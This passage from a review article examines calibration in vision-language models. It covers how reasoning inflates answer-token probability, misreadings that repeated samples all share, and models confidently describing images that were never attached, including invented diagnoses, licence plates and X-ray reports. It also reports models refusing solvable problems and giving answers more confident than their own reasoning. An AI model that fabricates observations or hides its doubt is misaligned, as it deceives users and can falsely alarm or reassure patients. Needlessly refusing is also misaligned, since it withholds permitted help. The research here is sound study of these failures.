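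They then counted how often the final answer appeared in the chain before the model gave it. Answers that appeared more often had higher token probability in every dataset and model, including among wrong answers. The count was almost unrelated to agreement or to the probability of "yes".

This correlation can't show that the mentions cause the confidence, so the researchers edited the chains. They took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B's chain contained its answer, replaced every exact occurrence of the answer in the chain with a placeholder, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy could not change. The table gives the rejection ratio for sequence probability and results from the same experiment on MathVista.

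| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked in the chain | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| As many random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered more than 90% of the ranking quality lost to reasoning. Masking random tokens recovered much less, so disrupting the text with placeholders explains only a small part of the gain. This control is imperfect because many of the randomly masked tokens were probably filler words. Other measures recovered less fully. Mean token entropy went from 0.071 to 0.329, compared with 0.481 without reasoning.

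The MathVista evidence is weaker. Masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and masking random tokens made the ranking worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that random masking disrupts the structure of the mathematical reasoning. Masking the answer would do little here because it leaves in place the steps that imply it. If a chain still contains "40 − 30 =", a model can fill in the missing 10. The result is therefore compatible with implicit answer conditioning but doesn't confirm it.

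In a smaller experiment, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B answer 200 MathVista questions, then reason and answer again over several turns with all its earlier text still in the conversation. After one round, the probability of the answer tokens was already close to 1. Token probability from a second attempt is therefore not an independent check on the first.

### When higher probability reflects better answers

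Step-by-step reasoning often improves answers, and a more accurate model should be more confident. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on accuracy using 473 multiple-choice questions with diagrams, charts or tables from local and national rounds of the US olympiad. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of only a letter, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 74.6% on the local questions and from 51.6% to 71.4% on the national ones.

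The average log-probability of the chosen option also rose on the local questions, from −0.310 to −0.072, or from a typical probability of about 73% without reasoning to 93% with it. Cui and colleagues present this as a benefit of reasoning, but they compared probabilities only on questions that the model answered correctly both with and without reasoning. Implicit answer conditioning would also raise the probability of those answers. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have had to check whether the probability of wrong answers rose by as much.

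They also covered parts of the images with a black square and measured how the answer's probability changed. A few regions had large effects when the model answered without reasoning, but the effects were spread more evenly when it used reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was comparing more of the visual evidence. But if the written reasoning stayed in place while they covered the image, it already implied the answer, and that alone might have made the probability change less.

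Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, made a similar comparison that included wrong answers. They tested seven models on more than 15,000 text-only questions in 57 subjects. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. Part of that difference may arise because right answers started with higher probabilities and so had less room to rise.

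In their tests, GPT-4o's expected calibration error over all questions fell from 0.13 to 0.11 with reasoning, because its accuracy improved. On questions where it chose the same option with and without reasoning, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.09. Its accuracy on those questions could not have changed, so the increase came from higher confidence alone. The error on unchanged answers rose for all seven models, and for Llama 3.1 8B it went from 0.06 to 0.21. Higher token probability reflects real improvement only to the extent that accuracy rises with it, and these models became more confident even when their answers stayed the same.

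### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

In the experiments by Welch and colleagues, the probability of "yes" was not systematically inflated in the same way. With prompted reasoning, its calibration error fell in 10 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, including all eight on MathVista and MMMU-Pro, but rose for all four models on OK-VQA, where reasoning had made them less accurate. Its ranking of answers improved in six combinations and got worse in ten. The ranking was worse for the Thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-8B than for the ordinary model on all four datasets.

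Results from text-only research are more favourable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On six sets of questions, the reasoning models had better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The tables list identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Leaving out either one would still give 27 of 30, if the other figures are right.

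On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a Qwen2.5 model retrained to reason was better calibrated than the ordinary version, with a calibration error of 0.042 compared with 0.129. Better accuracy does not explain the difference, since the reasoning model was right 73% of the time and the ordinary one 72%. The reasoning model used a wider range of confidence levels, while the ordinary one reported about 85% or 95% confidence on more than four fifths of the questions.

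Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning model's chains and asked the model for its confidence again. When they removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109. When they cut the detours, leaving only steps that led directly to the final answer, it rose to 0.161, slightly worse than with no chain at all. The model's accuracy barely changed. They also showed ordinary models three examples of reasoning with detours, and the calibration error of one, GLM-4-32B, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Adding "Wait" to the end of a chain to make it longer brought no reliable gain, so the improvement apparently came from considering other answers rather than from length.

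These findings are consistent with the damage to token probability. A chain that considers two candidates and rejects one can make the final tokens highly predictable and still lead the model to report only 70% confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports this distinction. In its text-only tests of four reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a score from token probabilities did in four of seven cases. The paper suggests that uncertainty in reasoning models is spread over the whole chain, so the probability of the answer alone misses much of it. Stated confidence still needs caution because, as the title indicates, it tracks commitment more than correctness, and a model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer.

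Other text-only studies reach different conclusions about stated confidence, partly because they measure different things. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence correlated more strongly with correctness in reasoning models than in ordinary models. Reasoning models also gave less rounded confidence scores, with 61% being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for ordinary models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, calibration error on those questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on them was zero, the models must have become more confident in their wrong answers.

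*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. But the test had the model predict how confident experts were in each statement, so a model could overstate the experts' certainty and still judge its own answers well.

The effect of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used text problems with several valid solutions and counted a model as overconfident if it was too sure that its list of solutions was complete. Models were markedly overconfident with short chains of reasoning, and less so with long chains that explored more possibilities. This supports Yoon and colleagues' emphasis on exploring alternatives.

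Considering alternatives may help less with images. For a factual question, the model can generate a competing name in its chain and compare it with the first. When it misreads a diagram, the competing answer depends on a different reading, so the model has to re-examine its interpretation of the image. o3 reasons with images and is better calibrated, which would fit this idea but does not establish it. Doubt written in the chain may also not affect the final score, as in the earlier example from Qwen3-VL-4B.

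Step-by-step reasoning therefore most clearly makes confidence less reliable when confidence is measured by the probability of the final answer's tokens. For stated confidence, the evidence favours reasoning on many text questions but is mixed on images.

### Misreadings that every sample repeats

Agreement between sampled answers held up best under reasoning, which makes it the obvious replacement for token probability, but it takes a lot of compute. The Thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-8B generated about 1,370 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten samples would take nearly 14,000. Welch and colleagues found that fewer samples still gave a useful, though less accurate, ranking.

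Checking whether samples agree also can't reveal a misreading that every sample repeats, such as GPT-5.2's misreading of the drone's path. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such repetition is on a simple visual task. The task was to list, in order, eight coloured dots drawn along a spiral. People were right almost every time, however tight the spiral, but GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 95% on loose spirals to 20% on tight ones.

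The researchers ran each model three times on 300 images and compared pairs of runs that failed on the same image. Both runs gave the same wrong sequence in 42% of these pairs for Kimi-K3, 47% for GPT-5.4, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 74% for GLM-4.6V. Eight dots can come in 40,320 orders, so random errors would hardly ever match. In many of the errors, the model jumped to a dot on the next turn of the spiral. For GPT-5.4, comparing two runs would have missed nearly half of the cases in which both were wrong.

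The visual encoder is part of the cause. Hong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors inside Qwen3-VL-8B to predict the colour of the next dot on a line. The best accuracy from the encoder's vectors was 57% when the line stood alone and 37% when another line ran along each side, compared with 14% for guessing. The model's own accuracy at following the line fell from 100% to 28%. Sampling adds randomness when the language model picks its words, after the encoder has finished, so running the model again on the same image can't restore information the encoder has lost.

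Models can also repeat the same wrong answer on ordinary exam questions. In the chemistry tests by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered about 57% of the questions correctly without written reasoning, yet on average about 92% of its five answers to a question agreed. It failed all five attempts on about a third of the local questions. GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, had a much narrower gap between accuracy (78%) and agreement (89%). That fits the finding that reasoning makes agreement more informative, though the two models differ in many other ways.

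Changing the image slightly between samples can expose some repeated misreadings. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, started from semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ P(s) log P(s),

where P(s) is the share of answers with meaning s. Seven answers of 15 and three of 10 give about 0.61 with natural logarithms, and ten identical answers give 0. On deliberately misleading images, Qwen2.5-VL's entropy stayed low for many wrong answers, especially when its internal representation of the image was sharply defined. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) reports a related weakness: semantic entropy rose only slightly when researchers disturbed an image, and failed to single out hallucinations.

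Huy and colleagues added faint random noise to the image before each of ten samples, kept the question fixed, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. On one set of misleading images, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.535 with ordinary semantic entropy to 0.650. Gemma3's rose only from 0.660 to 0.665 on that set, but from 0.700 to 0.776 on a second. Rewording the question as well made the answers vary more, but they then grouped by wording more than by image, so the extra variation was a poor measure of uncertainty about the image.

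Even at 0.650, many errors go undetected, and these tests did not examine long chains of thought. Adding noise also does little to expose some misreadings, because it changes individual pixels but leaves the shapes intact. The drone's path, for example, would still look diagonal.

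## Do models say so when the image is missing?

A missing image is the simplest case in which a model should admit a limit. If a user asks what a chest X-ray shows but forgets to attach it, any description must be invented, and researchers can tell this without checking a picture. Whether models point out the omission depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and the format of the reply. Across recent tests, the share of cases in which models answered anyway ranged from 1% to 90% or more.

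### Two hundred questions with no pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any picture. Their test, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The models, which the researchers accessed through APIs, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

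Some of the replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that supported its answer. Gemini 3 Pro said a newspaper was in Spanish at one reasoning setting and in Chinese at another. Invented details like these seem to vary more than misreadings such as the drone's slanting path, so repeated sampling might expose them more easily.

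When a request has no image, the model receives no visual tokens, but the question may still mention "this X-ray". In training, such questions normally come with an image, and an answer follows. In a hypothesis they did not test, Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict many of these answers from the question and their background knowledge, which can be the shortest route to a correct answer. If so, a model could produce a fluent description with or without an image.

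The 60% figure depends on an automated judge, GPT-5, which counted a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. This rule can err in both directions. A reply that refused to diagnose for safety reasons, without mentioning the image, would count as a mirage, while a detailed invented description containing the word "possibly" might not. The methods section mentions no human check of the judge's labels. With 200 questions, a 60% rate for a single model has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, but ten questions per category are too few to compare categories usefully.

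### Diagnoses from absent scans

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They asked for each diagnosis 200 times and never attached an image. "Normal" and replies that gave no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

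The prompt for this experiment falsely said that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushed the model towards giving one. The researchers also did not compare the results with how often real images of these kinds show disease. People seldom ask for an opinion on a mole that doesn't worry them, and pathology slides often come from suspicious tissue. The lean towards disease may therefore reflect what such images usually show rather than a particular bias towards alarming diagnoses.

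An invented normal result could do as much harm. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray it had not been given and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. That report would have falsely reassured a patient whose upload had failed.

### Is the model only playing along?

A sceptic could object that a question about "this X-ray" leads the model to pretend it has an image, much as a request for a story leads it to write fiction. The effect of the prompt's wording gives this objection some support. When Asadi and colleagues added a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data, most models described the absent image 90% to 100% of the time.

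Falsely stating that the number of attachments was 1 also made the models much less likely to notice that an image was missing. They had noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than in developer interfaces, possibly because the companies had added safeguards, but the false statement made the rates in the two settings similar.

The highest rates came from prompts that falsely told the model about an attachment, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the average of more than 60% came from the questions alone, except for a few to which the researchers added "Answer based on the image." to make clear that they were about a picture. Nothing in the replies showed that they were fiction. Faulty software could also easily produce the same misleading prompt by recording an attachment and then losing the file before it reaches the model. Some of these replies may have been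 role-play, but they would be no safer for someone who believed that the image had arrived.

### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks and calculated how much of its normal accuracy each model kept:

share kept = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

For four models, the average share was 70% to 80%. The paper also gives counts for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, so the accuracies can be calculated directly. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions, and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images. Each cell gives accuracy without images, then with them.

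| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MicroVQA | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |

In this table, the models kept between 47% and 75% of their accuracy without images, with an average of 63%. According to the paper, their accuracy without images was in every case greater than the gain from adding them. The counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest that the strongest of these models relied on images more than the headline claim implies.

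Random guessing accounts for part of the accuracy that remains without images. MicroVQA has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers the share it kept from 71% to 57%. Another of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% on it with images would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing.

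The models still did much better than chance, so the wording of the questions must contain useful clues. Asadi and colleagues showed this by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model couldn't process images, so it must have learned patterns in the questions and answers.

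These scores are weak evidence about whether models admit that an image is missing, and better evidence about the benchmarks. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt told the model that it must select exactly one answer, so it had no permitted way to object.

The researchers propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks above. Much of that loss would happen by chance, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because their wording led all three models to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images restored, below the 20% expected from guessing, but this score understates how much the model gets from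 the images.

### When the prompt admits that the image is gone

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the images were missing. In one condition, they sent the questions without images and did not mention the omission. In the other, they added that the image had been removed and asked the model to make its best guess and explain its choice. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the warning in 23, higher with it in 5 and equal in 2. If the warning made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

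The researchers infer that the model relies cautiously on what the question states when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though an image were there. That is possible, but the warning did more than inform the model about the image. It also required a written reason and conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still referred to a provided image. The comparison also covers only one model.

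Whatever the cause, the result matters for benchmark builders, who often look for questions that don't need their image by asking a model to guess without it. That check would miss questions that a model can answer only when nobody tells it the image is missing. One sentence about the missing image also changed how GPT-5.1 answered, even though it had no visual input in either condition.

### OpenAI's charts and the integer-only answer

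In its own version of the test, OpenAI removes the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measures how often a model answers anyway. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety-testing reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking for this situation. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The improvement carried over only modestly to AbstentionBench, a test that includes underspecified and unanswerable questions. GPT-5 Thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Although it had become much better at reporting a missing chart, it still answered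 nearly half of the questions it should have declined.

The rate rose again four months later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, separates prompts with strict output requirements from those with lenient ones.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

A strict prompt might tell the model to output only an integer, so the model would have to break the instruction to report that the chart is missing. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction and that this partly explains the high rate.

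The table supports that explanation only in part. Strict requirements added about 35 points to GPT-5.2's rate but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's, so the format did not force a model to answer. With lenient requirements, GPT-5.2 still answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1, so something other than the output format must have changed between the two models.

The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret. The GPT-5 card describes the score as the share of deceptive responses, while the GPT-5.1 card describes it as whether the model attempts an answer. The GPT-5 card also doesn't separate strict prompts from lenient ones. Some of the apparent increase could come from these differences.

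GPT-5.2 still improved on deception overall. OpenAI classed 1.6% of its responses in real ChatGPT traffic as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deceptive responses included final answers that were more confident than the model's own reasoning. A model can therefore have a low average rate of deception across all traffic and still fail very often in one uncommon situation.

Later system cards give little idea of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. It also reports that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context in health conversations when information may be missing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test in its contents and estimates deception the same way.

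The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) doesn't include one either. That card forecasts a 10% reduction in concealed uncertainty compared with GPT-5.5, but the simulation behind the forecast excludes conversations with images. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safe responses to disallowed requests that combine text and images, which is a different problem.

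Researchers outside Anthropic and Google ran Phantom-0, a rough counterpart to OpenAI's test, on Claude and Gemini. Its rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because the questions, prompts and scoring all differ.

### School problems with an option to decline

In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan collected 376 mathematics problems for grades 6 to 8 that students cannot solve without the figure. They gave each problem to six models, three times with the figure and three times without it. Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of runs.

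The prompt made declining easy because its fixed reply format had one field for marking the problem as unsolvable and another for listing the missing information. The problem text could also still contain an anonymised image tag, which may have been a hint that a figure belonged there.

OpenAI's o3 was tested in both this study and the CharXiv test. It gave deceptive replies 87% of the time when the charts were removed, but attempted only 2.4% of the school problems without their figures. The explicit option to decline is the most likely reason for the difference, but the questions and scoring also differed, and neither study tested the effect of that option alone. The reply format had a similarly large effect on the small text-only model that answered puzzles about a pencil in a box.

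Some of the few answers to problems without figures did not rely on an invented picture. One problem is to find the perimeter of a wire picture frame bent around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle. The figure shows the wire forming a row of semicircular bumps, and the correct answer is 62.8 inches. In one run without the figure, o3 assumed a plain rectangle and answered 36. Grok 4 declined to answer in one of its runs and asked for the figure or a description of the wire's path.

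One drawback of readiness to decline is that models also decline problems that contain everything needed to solve them. They did so in 7% to 32% of runs with the figures supplied.

| Model | Declined, no figure | Declined, with figure | Wrong, with figure | Right, with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 16% | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 13% | 49% | 38% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 95% | 7% | 59% | 34% |
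| Grok 4 | 99% | 32% | 28% | 41% |
| o3 | 98% | 19% | 27% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 11% | 32% | 58% |

Some of those refusals may have been sensible, if the model could not make out the figure and would otherwise have guessed. But a model that refuses often can still be unreliable when it answers. Grok 4 declined about three times as often as o4-mini, yet only 59% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 65% for o4-mini.

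### From missing images to misread ones

The same table shows that a missing-image test reveals little about misread images. All six models nearly always declined to answer when the figure was absent. When the figure was present, they could still decline, but they gave wrong answers in 27% to 59% of runs.

Many of these errors began with a misreading. Croteau and Heffernan examined 68 problems that at least one reasoning model had solved and every non-reasoning model had failed. They checked one failed response to each problem and found that the model had misread the figure in 58 cases and declined to answer in 9. They chose these problems because the two groups of models differed on them, so the proportions don't apply to all 376 problems. In an example from elsewhere in the study, o4-mini misread the height of a parallelogram on a grid as 7 squares instead of 5, marked the problem as solvable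 and gave the area as 21 instead of 15.

When an image is missing, the model receives no visual tokens and can learn to respond to their absence. A model that misreads an image still receives visual tokens, which may contain no sign of the error, as when an encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a heptagon and a hexagon. Training a model to report missing images may therefore do little to help it flag misreadings. Testing a model with inconclusive images and searching its internal states for doubt are separate tests.

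A model that invents missing images may still use real ones. Gemini 3 Pro produced many of the most elaborate descriptions of images it was never given, yet its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA more than doubled when the images were included. Its behaviour when an image is missing can't be used to estimate how often it misreads a real scan.

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and their descriptions of absent ones, although the paper reports no blind comparison. Models often introduced invented descriptions with phrases such as "Based on the image provided". Neither such phrases nor plentiful visual detail is good evidence that a model used the image, let alone interpreted it correctly.

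Software can check that a request contains an image before sending it, rather than relying on the model to detect that one is missing. Asadi and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's answers with and without the image, since answers that stay the same probably don't depend on it. In a companion study, they report that a system built around such checks eliminated mirages from models that interpret heart images, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

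Such a comparison is much less suited to catching misreadings. GPT-5.2 appears to have used the drawing of the drone when it concluded that the path was slanted. Removing the drawing might well change its answer, which would show that the model had used the drawing but not that it had misread the drawing.

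## Do models register doubts that they do not express?

When a model answers without enough evidence, it may have no internal sign that evidence is missing, or it may have one that it does not express. These two failures need different remedies, but replies alone seldom show which one occurred. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tried to distinguish them by testing 16 models on physics videos and then examining the internal states of three open-weight models.

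### Matched pairs of videos

The test has 1,404 pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable item. A physics simulator generated the videos, so the researchers know what happened in every scene. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable version. In another 500, the unanswerable video stops early in a process too sensitive to small differences to predict, such as dice tumbling down steps. The remaining 702 pairs use the same video for both items, but the unanswerable question asks for a detail nobody could observe or for something meaningless, such as the weight of the colour red.

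The models replied in free text, and three language models voted on whether each reply abstained. A reply that hedged but still gave an answer counted as an answer. When a question asked for a specific choice, the voting instructions also counted "neither" as abstaining. That rule is too broad for scenes where a ball can land in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else, because "neither bin" is then a definite prediction.

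### The PECS score

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable items on which a model abstains, and false abstention is the share of answerable items on which it abstains. Pramono and colleagues combine them with accuracy on the answerable items in the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention).

A model that always answers scores zero, even if it gets every answerable item right, because its abstention recall and false abstention rate are both 0% and the score depends on the difference between them. A model that always abstains also scores zero, since both rates are 100%, and its accuracy is zero as well. Abstaining at random on half the items scores zero too. Only a model that answers every answerable item correctly and abstains on all the others scores 1.

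A model that gets 63% of the answerable items right can't have a PECS above 0.63, however well it abstains, so a low score can reflect weakness in physics or visual perception as well as a failure to abstain.

### What permission to abstain changes

The ordinary prompt told the model that its output would guide a robot in real time and asked for a final answer, which probably favoured answering. It did not mention abstaining. A second prompt added one sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The table gives results for six of the models, with figures for the second prompt after the arrows.

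| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 65% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72% → 71% | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% → 66% | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.018 → 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% → 52% | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
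| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score with the ordinary prompt, 0.292, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget had the best with permission to abstain, 0.568. The extra sentence giving that permission raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall by 56 points and its false abstention by about 3, so the model could evidently distinguish most of the unanswerable items from the answerable ones and was not simply abstaining more often on both. Gemma was much less selective.

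This does not show whether the model already had the doubt before it was asked. The sentence may have let the model express a doubt that the ordinary prompt suppressed, or it may have made the model look for gaps that it would otherwise have ignored. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) proposes a measure of the same difference for unedited photographs. The measure is how much more often a model identifies unanswerable questions when asked to judge them than it abstains when simply asked to answer.

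### Impossible questions and missing evidence

Models abstained about four times as often on impossible questions as on videos with missing evidence (median across the 16 models). The larger Qwen3-VL Instruct model abstained on 82% of the nonsensical questions about the unpredictable scenes but on only 13% of the videos that stopped early. When asked for the weight of the colour red, it replied that a colour has no weight. It could work that out from the question alone, whereas recognising missing evidence requires comparing what the question needs with what the video contains.

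The size of this difference is uncertain. The fourfold figure comes from an evaluation that the researchers ran before they found duplicated clips and mismatched questions in the benchmark. It also depends on ratios between very small numbers. GPT-5 at medium effort had a ratio of 197 on the unpredictable scenes because it abstained on 0.1% of the shortened videos. On the corrected versions it abstained on 6%, which would reduce the ratio to between 2 and 3. Redoing the whole calculation with corrected figures wherever they exist gives a median of about three. (The corrected runs took place months later, so this comparison is rough.)

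Models also seem to abstain more often when it is obvious that information is missing. In the earlier evaluation, they abstained in 27% of the scenes that plainly hid the crucial event, such as two balls racing through a tunnel, but in only 5% of the other scenes in the wall set. With the ordinary prompt, no model abstained when asked whether a block would slide off a surface.

### Invented observations and doubts in the reasoning

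Pramono and colleagues call a definite answer to an unanswerable question a confabulation. They sampled about 100 confabulations from each of six models and had Claude Opus 4.6 classify them. Between 87% and 99% included an invented observation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, described an object that entered from the right after one second, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back, though the video showed none of this. The classifier's labels for invented observations matched those of two human annotators 97% of the time. The task partly explains the high rate, since a model that explains a definite answer about an unseen event will almost inevitably cite something it did not see.

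Reasoning helped some models abstain but not others. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an abstention recall of 49% with reasoning on and 34% with it off. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% at both its default and its low reasoning budget. GPT-5 fell from 12% without reasoning to 10% at high effort. The large Qwen3-VL model scored 29% in its Thinking variant and 38% in its Instruct variant.

In about 24% of the Thinking variant's sampled confabulations, the reasoning included doubt about the visual evidence but the reply gave a definite answer. This is the most direct sign of unexpressed doubt, because the doubt is written in the reasoning. The evidence is weak for the researchers' further claim that this model doubts the most and acts on it the least. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 20%, and a four-point difference is well within chance for samples of this size. The samples also contain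 only failures, so they exclude every case in which doubt led a model to abstain. When allowed to abstain, the Thinking variant had higher recall than the Instruct variant, at 74% compared with 66%.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same disconnection inside single chains of thought. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 22.5% of its chains. The researchers cut each of these chains just before the hesitation and again one sentence later, kept the answer fixed, and computed the model's confidence from the probabilities of the digits it could report. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale in 78.5% of cases, and it did not tend to fall. One sentence leaves little room to finish a recheck, so successful rechecks are unlikely to explain the steady confidence.

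### What a linear probe measures

Written doubt is available only when a model writes out its reasoning. To look for doubt elsewhere, researchers examine hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the network computes for each token. A linear probe is a small classifier that they train on these vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a hidden state h, it computes

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

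where w·h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is a learned constant. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (1, 3) for answerable items and (4, 3) for unanswerable ones. The probe would learn to rely on the first number and ignore the second.

When Pramono and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of pair, it separated the two classes perfectly from the first layer. This is not evidence of doubt, because the probe only had to detect a wall in the picture. So they trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on videos with and without walls separated sensible from nonsensical questions about the unpredictable scenes with an AUROC of 0.91. Both items in each test pair used the same video, so detecting walls could not help.

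That was the best score among 12 such combinations for this model, and the worst was 0.57. The combinations most relevant to vision scored in between. A probe trained on walls scored 0.76 on videos that stopped early, and one trained on those videos scored 0.88 on walls. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 37 layers for each combination.

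To check whether the probes succeeded only on items where the model abstained, the researchers retrained and retested them using only unanswerable items that the model had answered anyway, matched with answerable ones. The best combination fell only from 0.91 to 0.87, and most of the others changed little. Results were broadly similar for Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. So the hidden states usually differed between answerable and unanswerable items even when the replies did not show it.

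### Steering the model towards abstention

Hidden states contain much information that never affects a reply. For example, a probe could probably tell bright videos from dark ones even if brightness never affected an answer. Researchers also train the probe with labels that the model doesn't have. A probe may therefore decode a signal that the model doesn't use.

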